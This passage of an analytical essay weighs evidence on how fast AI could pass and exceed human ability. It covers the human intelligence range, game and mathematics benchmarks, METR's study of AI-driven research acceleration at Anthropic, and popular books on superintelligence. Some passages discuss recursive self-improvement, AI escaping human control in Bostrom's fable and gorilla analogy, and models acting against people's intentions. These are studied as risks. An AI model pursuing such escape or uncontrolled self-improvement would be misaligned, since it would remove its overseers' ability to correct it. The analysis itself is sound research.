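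Her objection convincingly counters the inference from similar brains to fast progress, but it gives no reason to expect slow progress. It is also compatible with intelligence far above the human range. Hsu argues that even the most gifted people carry hundreds of harmful genetic variants, so nobody has yet seen the shared design working at its best. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that the human range would be more informative if biologists found out what causes it. For example, if clever people turned out to use more energy for thinking, more computing power might also help machines a lot.

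### Brain size and IQ

Brain size is one measurable difference between people. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts its standard deviation at about 10 per cent of the average. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres.

People with larger brains tend to have higher IQs, but the link is weak. An analysis from 2005 found a correlation of 0.33, close to the figure Grace used. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24, which means brain size accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. They suspect selective reporting has inflated the published results somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation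 of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from the UK Biobank.

Even a weak correlation between brain size and IQ can matter if the change in size is big enough. Doubling a brain would move it about seven standard deviations up the human distribution. That corresponds to a rise of about 36 IQ points using the older correlation and about 26 using the newer one. Grace very roughly estimates that this would add 300 Elo points at chess, whereas chess programs gained 30 to 60 points from each doubling of their hardware. If machines that thought more like people gained as much from extra hardware as brains seem to, they might cross the human range much faster than chess programs did.

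Grace calls each of the correlations in this estimate problematic. For instance, people with larger brains may have been better nourished as children, so we can't infer from the figures what enlarging a brain would do.

The same arithmetic also partly supports Yudkowsky. A chimpanzee's brain is between a quarter and a third the size of ours. If the newer correlation held that far down, a person with a brain that small would have an expected IQ of roughly 48 to 58. Most people in that range can talk, which no chimpanzee can do. So the difference between humans and chimpanzees is probably more than an extreme version of the differences among people.

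### Small differences and large results

The range of human ability looks wide or narrow depending on what is measured. The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used IQ tests, compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with a true zero, such as running speed. In his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*, he found that the best usually did only two or three times as well as the worst.

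Achievements vary far more. AI Impacts cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100.

These findings fit together if success depends on several abilities whose effects multiply. A scientist might need to find a good problem, solve it and write up the answer. Someone who was 2.5 times as good as a colleague at each of these three steps would produce almost 16 times as much. With five steps, it would be about 98 times as much.

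AI Impacts treats the large differences in achievement as evidence that the human range is wide. But a machine needn't take longer to cross a wide range in results than to cross the narrower range at each step behind them. If it improved by 10 per cent a year at each of the three steps, it would cover a factor of 2.5 in each in about ten years. Because the three factors multiply, its results would improve by a factor of about 16 in the same ten years.

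### How long machines took to cross the range

The record of actual machines partly avoids these measurement problems. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957 with a program rated about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. That figure comes from Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish that a program is stronger overall. AI Impacts puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above the human record of 2882 that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

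In 2020, AI Impacts published similar histories in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. StarCraft is a fast-moving computer war game. ImageNet is a large collection of pictures, and the task is to name what each one shows within five guesses.

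| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | above the best human, 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | above the best human, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | above the best human, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner, 1998 | high professional, about 2019 | about 21 |
| ImageNet | untrained person, about 2012 | trained person, about 2015 | 3 |

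If the human range were a tiny part of the scale, the board-game programs should have shot through it. Chess programs didn't even speed up or slow down as they passed the best players. They gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the top program stood at 3558. (Programs and people mostly play in separate rating systems, so the comparison is approximate.)

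How long AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on where the measurement starts. In September 2015, no Go program had ever beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Go programs took decades to cross the whole human range but only a few months to cross the top of it. AlphaGo Zero later went from random moves to superhuman play in three days, but only because researchers had spent decades learning how to build such a program. A forecast of sudden progress could refer to the training of a single system or to research across the whole field, and the time these take can differ ten-thousandfold.

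Using games to compare minds is also a problem because a beginner and a grandmaster differ mainly in practice. A commenter on Grace's article suggested that a clever person and a dull one might be quite close together if neither had trained, and that chess programs spent most of those 49 years closing the gap that practice creates. The ImageNet result gives this view little support, since programs there crossed the gap between untrained and trained people in only three years.

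Chess programmers also spent much of this time waiting for faster computers. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, it doubled about 24 times between 1957 and 2006. At Grace's figure of 30 to 60 points per doubling, that accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the rise. A field that doubled its computing power every six months would reach 24 doublings in 12 years. The 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range are therefore good evidence that the range is wide, but not of how many years a better-funded field would need to cross it.

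### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, but Grace's record of the games persuaded him that something was wrong with it. He tried several ways to reconcile the two.

He started with Grace's own theory that people carry different numbers of harmful mutations. He accepted that this could explain why people vary, but not why they vary so much compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

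Alexander then considered whether the brain is bad at chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. The brain may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with good players using more of its real power. On this theory, machines should cross the range of human ability quickly on tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander thought driving was such a task, since it involves recognising objects and moving among them, yet self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. They have improved since he wrote. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that its cars had far fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers did over the same distance. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, so driving,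 like chess, took machines a long time.

His boldest suggestion was that the human range is immense. If a mouse scored 10 on a scale for all animals and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level would need another 45 to reach Einstein's at the same speed. He compared people to whales, which vary more in size than all smaller animals put together. Progress through the human range would then be slow. But evolution would also have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which is worrying because it would suggest that intelligence, like a hydrogen bomb, is easy to scale up once the basic design works.

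Alexander's evidence for this was a comparison of brain sizes that his own figures don't support. He said the largest and smallest brains in the sample of 46 men differ by about as much as the smallest differs from a chimpanzee's. The first difference is 450 cubic centimetres, and the second is 550 to 775. He also regarded brain size as a very weak measure of intelligence, and its low correlation with IQ supports that view.

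The remaining explanation, which looks best today, is that a machine may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so its overall performance falls within the human range. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and a machine takes one year to pass through the human range in each. If it begins on a new skill every two years, it will take 19 years to get above the range in all ten. So a machine can take decades to pass through the human range on a whole job, even if the range for each skill is as narrow as Yudkowsky's picture implies.

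Alexander accepted that machines' abilities are uneven but found it suspicious that their average so often fell within the range of human scores. One of his readers gave a good explanation, which was that people hold contests between humans and machines only in tasks where both have a chance, and so not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Language models have now passed through much of the human range in mathematics. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best models at the time solved fewer than 7 per cent. On a sample of the problems, a doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent. Google's Minerva reached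 50 per cent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 per cent on a subset of the problems in September 2024. Models went from slightly better than the student to slightly better than the medallist in a little over two years.

| Date | Result | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Two Google DeepMind systems reach the silver-medal standard at the Olympiad, with 28 points out of 42 | They translated the problems into formal language, and allowed up to three days for problems that contestants had hours to solve |
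| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reach the gold-medal standard, with 35 points | They gave the models the problems in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit |
| October 2026 | An unreleased OpenAI model solves or makes progress on 372 research problems | They chose about 4,000 problems and mostly gave the model a single prompt for each |
| November 2026 | Claude and Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge guided the approach |

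OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) describes how the company prompted the model. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the 4,000 research problems. No human mathematician could have worked through that many, so the result combines great ability with an enormous capacity for work.

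Every mathematician who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had failed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November. He and Claude produced it together. Alpöge steered the work at first, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

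AI took less than four and a half years to get from Minerva's 50 per cent on school problems to the Riemann hypothesis. That is about a tenth of the time chess programs needed, but far longer than Alexander's single day.

The same generation of models falls far short of Einstein in other respects. In METR's tests, for example, they did poorly at designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Mathematicians had also had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before anyone proved it, whereas Einstein's greatest achievement was a theory that nobody had asked for. A single point on Yudkowsky's line can't represent a system that proves famous theorems but is worse than ordinary people at other intellectual work. Researchers would get a different date for the crossing depending on whether they placed the system by its best, worst or average ability.

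### What Yudkowsky says now

Yudkowsky has partly conceded that ordinary and exceptional human minds are further apart than he had thought. In a 2023 interview he said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. In 2025 someone wrote on X that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart of the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied, "I underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism."

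He qualified this by saying that the distance was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also said that this was one of the few questions on which his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won. He was apparently referring to a 2021 exchange with Christiano about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 per cent or more, and Christiano at 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but since both thought it unlikely, the result favours his general view only slightly.

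His reply started an argument about what the picture was meant to show. Some readers were puzzled that he had conceded anything, because they had always taken the picture to be about the huge space above Einstein, and nothing language models have done shows that space to be small. Others remembered a much stronger claim about how quickly AI would improve. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had said he expected a rapid rise within weeks or hours, not years or decades, and people who worked with him recalled expecting AI to go from almost useless to overwhelming in months at most.

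The 2008 essay supports the first group, since it compares brain designs and doesn't mention how long anything will take. But Yudkowsky sided with the second, confirming that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He said he hadn't thought the space above Einstein was in question.

His defenders also reply that language models are a special case. They learn by imitating human writing, which is easy to collect in vast amounts from ordinary people but very hard to collect in quantity from geniuses. Such a system would improve quickly until it roughly matched its examples and then slow down, even if the gap between ordinary and brilliant minds were small. A different kind of AI might still cross that gap quickly.

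This explanation could be used to excuse any slow crossing of the human range, but mathematics provides some evidence for it. A computer can check many mathematical answers, so models can learn from their own successful attempts instead of from human examples. AI went from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. Where answers are harder to check, as in philosophy or in choosing which problem to work on, models still have to learn mostly from people and may stay within the human range for much longer.

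## Whether AI is now speeding up its own improvement

AI companies now use their models to write code and help design the next models, so people no longer have to judge this feedback loop by analogy with apes or computer chips. Researchers can measure whether AI progress has sped up and try to estimate how much of any speedup is due to AI. Faster research alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, which also requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner.

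### How strong the feedback has to be

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems to look for further improvements. In a software-only intelligence explosion, this loop keeps accelerating without any new chips.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this possibility in 2025 for Forethought, a research nonprofit, using a returns parameter called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. (Ord's equation contains a different r, but in both cases 1 is the border between exponential and hyperbolic growth.)

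Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their effort is proportional to software efficiency. If r is 1.4, doubling efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64. Each doubling therefore takes 1.64 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes only 82 per cent as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the last, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 19 per cent longer.

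| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6 months | 4.9 months | 2.7 months | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance falls as the system improves if r is above 1, and rises if r is below 1.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of that line. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. They put the chance that automated research would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent.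 They also expected r to fall as software approached its limits, so an explosion could start and then die away.

### The length of tasks AI can do

METR mainly measures AI ability by time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, gives each model six attempts at each one, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks close to that length, it always succeeded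 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months over the six years to March 2025, so progress has clearly sped up since then. But Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months, and the latest figure is only slightly shorter. Time horizons alone are therefore weak evidence that progress accelerated during 2026.

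Tests of the method support the trend in time horizons more than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so one estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

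Doublings of the time horizon don't all reflect the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This means progress in ability could be speeding up or slowing down even if the doubling time stays steady.

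The tasks also leave out much of what makes research hard. They are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. Real projects involve colleagues, knowledge of earlier attempts, and goals that nobody has fully spelled out. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result. METR's *Notes* describes its March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark. A model could have a very long time horizon and still be poor at choosing which experiment to run.

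### Predicting text

OpenAI has proposed measuring AI progress by pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which doesn't depend on human task times. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually comes next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress on this measure is the key to understanding AI's advances. His article includes the company's own figures.

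overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model that produced the mathematics.

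In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on code that the models had not seen in training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, and takes less than one at the new rate. Forecasters using standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have expected a slowdown.

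The break is striking, but it is based on 13 models from one company. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and the published losses may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord worries the shape of the curve comes from OpenAI's measurement method, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

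Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's loss curve. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to using loss alone to set limits on AI development, as Pachocki's proposal might encourage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his three objections:

- Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get feedback. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137, against o3's 149.
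- Companies could change their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker, and so avoid a limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions.

The last two objections concern regulation, but the first matters for measuring progress. From GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss barely moved, so loss alone would not have shown how much they improved. The sudden fall in loss in 2026 is good evidence that pretraining improved quickly, but it doesn't show whether AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast. It also doesn't show the cause, which could be larger training runs, better data, better algorithms or help from AI.

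### Anthropic from the inside

To investigate the causes, METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staff numbers and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its main figures:

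| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How fast are scores rising on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks? | 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| What happens to that figure under other methods of analysis? | it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 |
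| What if the comparison includes models from every developer? | 1.4 times as fast |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | perhaps 80 per cent |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That argument is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included, but only Anthropic and METR have seen the details.

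Outsiders can't check the rest of the case either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The finding that progress has sped up is fairly well supported, but the estimate of how much of the speedup is due to AI is an informed guess.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

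According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power, the obvious alternative explanation, does not account for the acceleration in AI progress. AI companies have been buying more chips every year, but steady growth in computing power would produce steady progress, so only faster growth could explain an acceleration.

Hiring could also speed up research without any contribution from AI. METR had staffing figures and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but this was a judgement rather than an experimental result.

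New training methods are a more serious rival explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found an acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those companies were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each question. One measure, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such problems.

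This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably drove much of the acceleration in late 2025. If it fully explained the acceleration, progress should slow again once companies had used up the easy gains from the new methods. But Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and if its models help build them, better data is partly a product of the feedback loop.

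### Does AI make developers faster?

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a controlled trial to isolate AI's effect on how fast programmers work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

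METR began another trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. However, many participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated its effect, and METR decided to change the design.

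The two trials are good evidence that AI's benefits were small or negative in early 2025 and had probably improved by the end of that year. They are weak evidence about late 2026, when time horizons are more than 20 times as long. Such trials also become harder to run as AI becomes harder to work without.

Companies have used surveys instead, but the 2025 trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

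Counting code avoids this problem, but the amount of code doesn't directly measure productivity. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that this implies researchers are at least twice as productive. If other tasks had taken half their time and each piece of code still required the same amount of that other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. The eightfold rise suggests that researchers could shift towards the work AI had sped up. In a common economic model that gives coding and other work a weight of one half each, eight times as much coding and the same amount of other work produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

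Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and there is good reason to doubt them. When code is easy to produce, people write more of it for ideas that don't work out, so eight times as much code would bring a much smaller rise in useful results. None of these studies measures how quickly a company finds better ways to train AI, which is what r concerns.

### Chips and experiments

Sceptics argue that even a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. The table shows how much this matters if a company's computing power stays fixed and is given the same weight as labour.

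| AI multiplies research labour by... | Total research effort if labour can partly replace computing power | Total research effort if each strictly limits the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 10 times | just under 2 times |

In the middle column, effort is √(L × C), where L is labour and C is computing power, each starting at 1. In the last column, it is 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C), so extra labour from AI cannot double effort unless computing power also grows. This is the same kind of limit as in Amdahl's law.

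Even in the more favourable case, an explosion requires a higher r. With r at 1.4, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.64 times as much effort as the last. But if doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies total effort by only 1.41, each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent longer than the one before. Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 2. An r of 1.4 is therefore compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much research can be done without more chips.

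The best-known attempt to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research is a 2025 study by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour could replace computing power fairly easily, but it could not in a version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve leading models.

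Anthropic's acceleration provides some new evidence against the sceptics' view. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic roughly doubled its speed without faster growth in computing power. If computing power strictly set the pace, more labour would have made no difference, so he thinks the strongest version of the sceptics' view can be rejected.

The current speed-up from AI could be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, or it could be close to a ceiling. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped up progress by 1.7 times. In the last column of the table, a speed-up of that size would take almost six times as much labour, and any further increase in labour would add very little.

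Another possible obstacle, raised by Davidson, is that some methods may work only in very large models. Researchers, however clever, could not discover or benefit from these methods without larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Until that evidence is public, the sceptics' case about growth over several years remains plausible.

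### What would show that the process sustains itself

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first stage, moderately more confident in the second and slightly more confident in the third. The loop accelerates only if an improvement in AI leads, through all three stages, to a larger improvement, and he thinks this "still could go either way".

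| Finding | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI progress has sped up | In, from METR's work at Anthropic and from OpenAI's losses, though the size is uncertain |
| AI caused much of the speed-up | Partly in, for one company, and based largely on judgement |
| The speed-up continues when computing power and staff stop growing | Not in, since both have kept growing |
| Each doubling of software efficiency arrives sooner than the last while AI does most of the research | Not in |
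| AI gets better at choosing research directions, as well as at tasks that a computer can mark | Mostly not in |

The fourth finding would be the most direct evidence of a self-sustaining process, but no one could be sure of it until after several doublings. If the doublings came every few months, there might be little time to act on the finding.

Anthropic has set a lower threshold for what it calls dramatic acceleration. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the change must plausibly be due to AI. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads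 to superintelligence within a year. The threshold doesn't test whether the acceleration compounds, because a company could meet it by doubling its speed once and then staying at that speed.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. In August, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave even odds of this happening before 2029. Such a system would supply far more research labour, but the last two stages of the loop would still determine whether progress kept accelerating.

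AI progress could be very fast even if it did not keep accelerating. In that case, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress would take three to five years.

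## How popular books carried the arguments to the public

Solomonoff and Chalmers published their arguments in academic journals, which few people outside their fields read. Since the late 1980s, popular books have brought the same comparisons between human and machine minds to a far larger audience. The early books gave dates for their predictions. Later ones relied more on comparisons with animals, and the best known recent book says very little about how quickly machines would surpass humans.

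### Matching the brain's computing power

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well enough to compare it with a program that detects edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to do the retina's job. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and about 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by a number in between, 10,000, to get ten trillion (10^13) calculations a second for the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

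Both kinds of hardware in Moravec's forecast came early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about the forecast speed in 2003 for roughly $5 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was as fast. Neither could think like a person, so the idea that intelligence arrives once there is enough computing power failed this test.

Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the brain at 10^16 calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected AI to reach the human level by 2029 and set the Singularity in 2045. The later date comes from simple arithmetic:

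1. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 calculations a second make 10^26 in all.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy a computer that does 10^26 calculations a second by itself.
3. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on such computers, it would add 10^35 calculations a second every year.

Kurzweil concluded that the machine intelligence created in that one year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". This follows only if intelligence rises in proportion to calculations, an assumption Thorstad attacks with his figures on transistors.

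One strength of Kurzweil's method is that it tolerates large errors in estimating the brain's computing power. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only ten years. But hardware prices didn't fall as fast as he expected. He thought $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020, but a $700 graphics card sold that year performed about 3 × 10^13 at standard precision. His date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005, but the price of a desktop machine was a poor basis for the forecast, because the change is largely due to companies spending billions of dollars on data centres.

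### Good's argument as a life story

The filmmaker James Barrat made I. J. Good a central character in *Our Final Invention* (2013). In an extract from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat visits the university where Good spent his later career and talks to people who knew him.

Barrat notes that people who quote Good's line about the last invention people need ever make usually leave out the second half of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Barrat connects this hope with the Second World War, when Good helped to build and run some of the first electronic computers and saw them help to defeat Germany.

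Good later changed his mind, his assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat. Barrat found a 1998 note among Good's papers in which he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because competition between countries would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

Barrat restores Good's hopes and fears to the story, but he calls the argument for an intelligence explosion "a simple and elegant proof", which it isn't. Someone who read about the argument only in Barrat's book would learn a lot about Good but might never learn that the gains in intelligence could shrink with each generation of machines.

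### Sparrows and gorillas

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about some sparrows who are tired of building nests and decide that an owl could help them with the work and watch for the cat. They go looking for an owl egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle thinks they should first find out how to tame an owl, but the others say that getting an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends, and he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

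The fable is about control. It assumes that owls exist, that they are far stronger than sparrows, and that a chick grows up quickly. The corresponding claims about AI need arguments, which Bostrom gives in later chapters.

In the preface, he compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than we are, yet their survival now depends more on us than on them, because human brains have some abilities that theirs lack. Our survival might depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

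This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence brings no power. But humans owe their power to their numbers and accumulated technology as well as their intelligence, so the comparison fits a large population of AI systems with their own technology much better than it fits a single machine that has just become smarter than its designers.

Bostrom is more cautious than his imagery suggests. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He also treats the speed of takeoff as an open question, offering an equation and listing reasons on each side.

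### What *Superintelligence* changed

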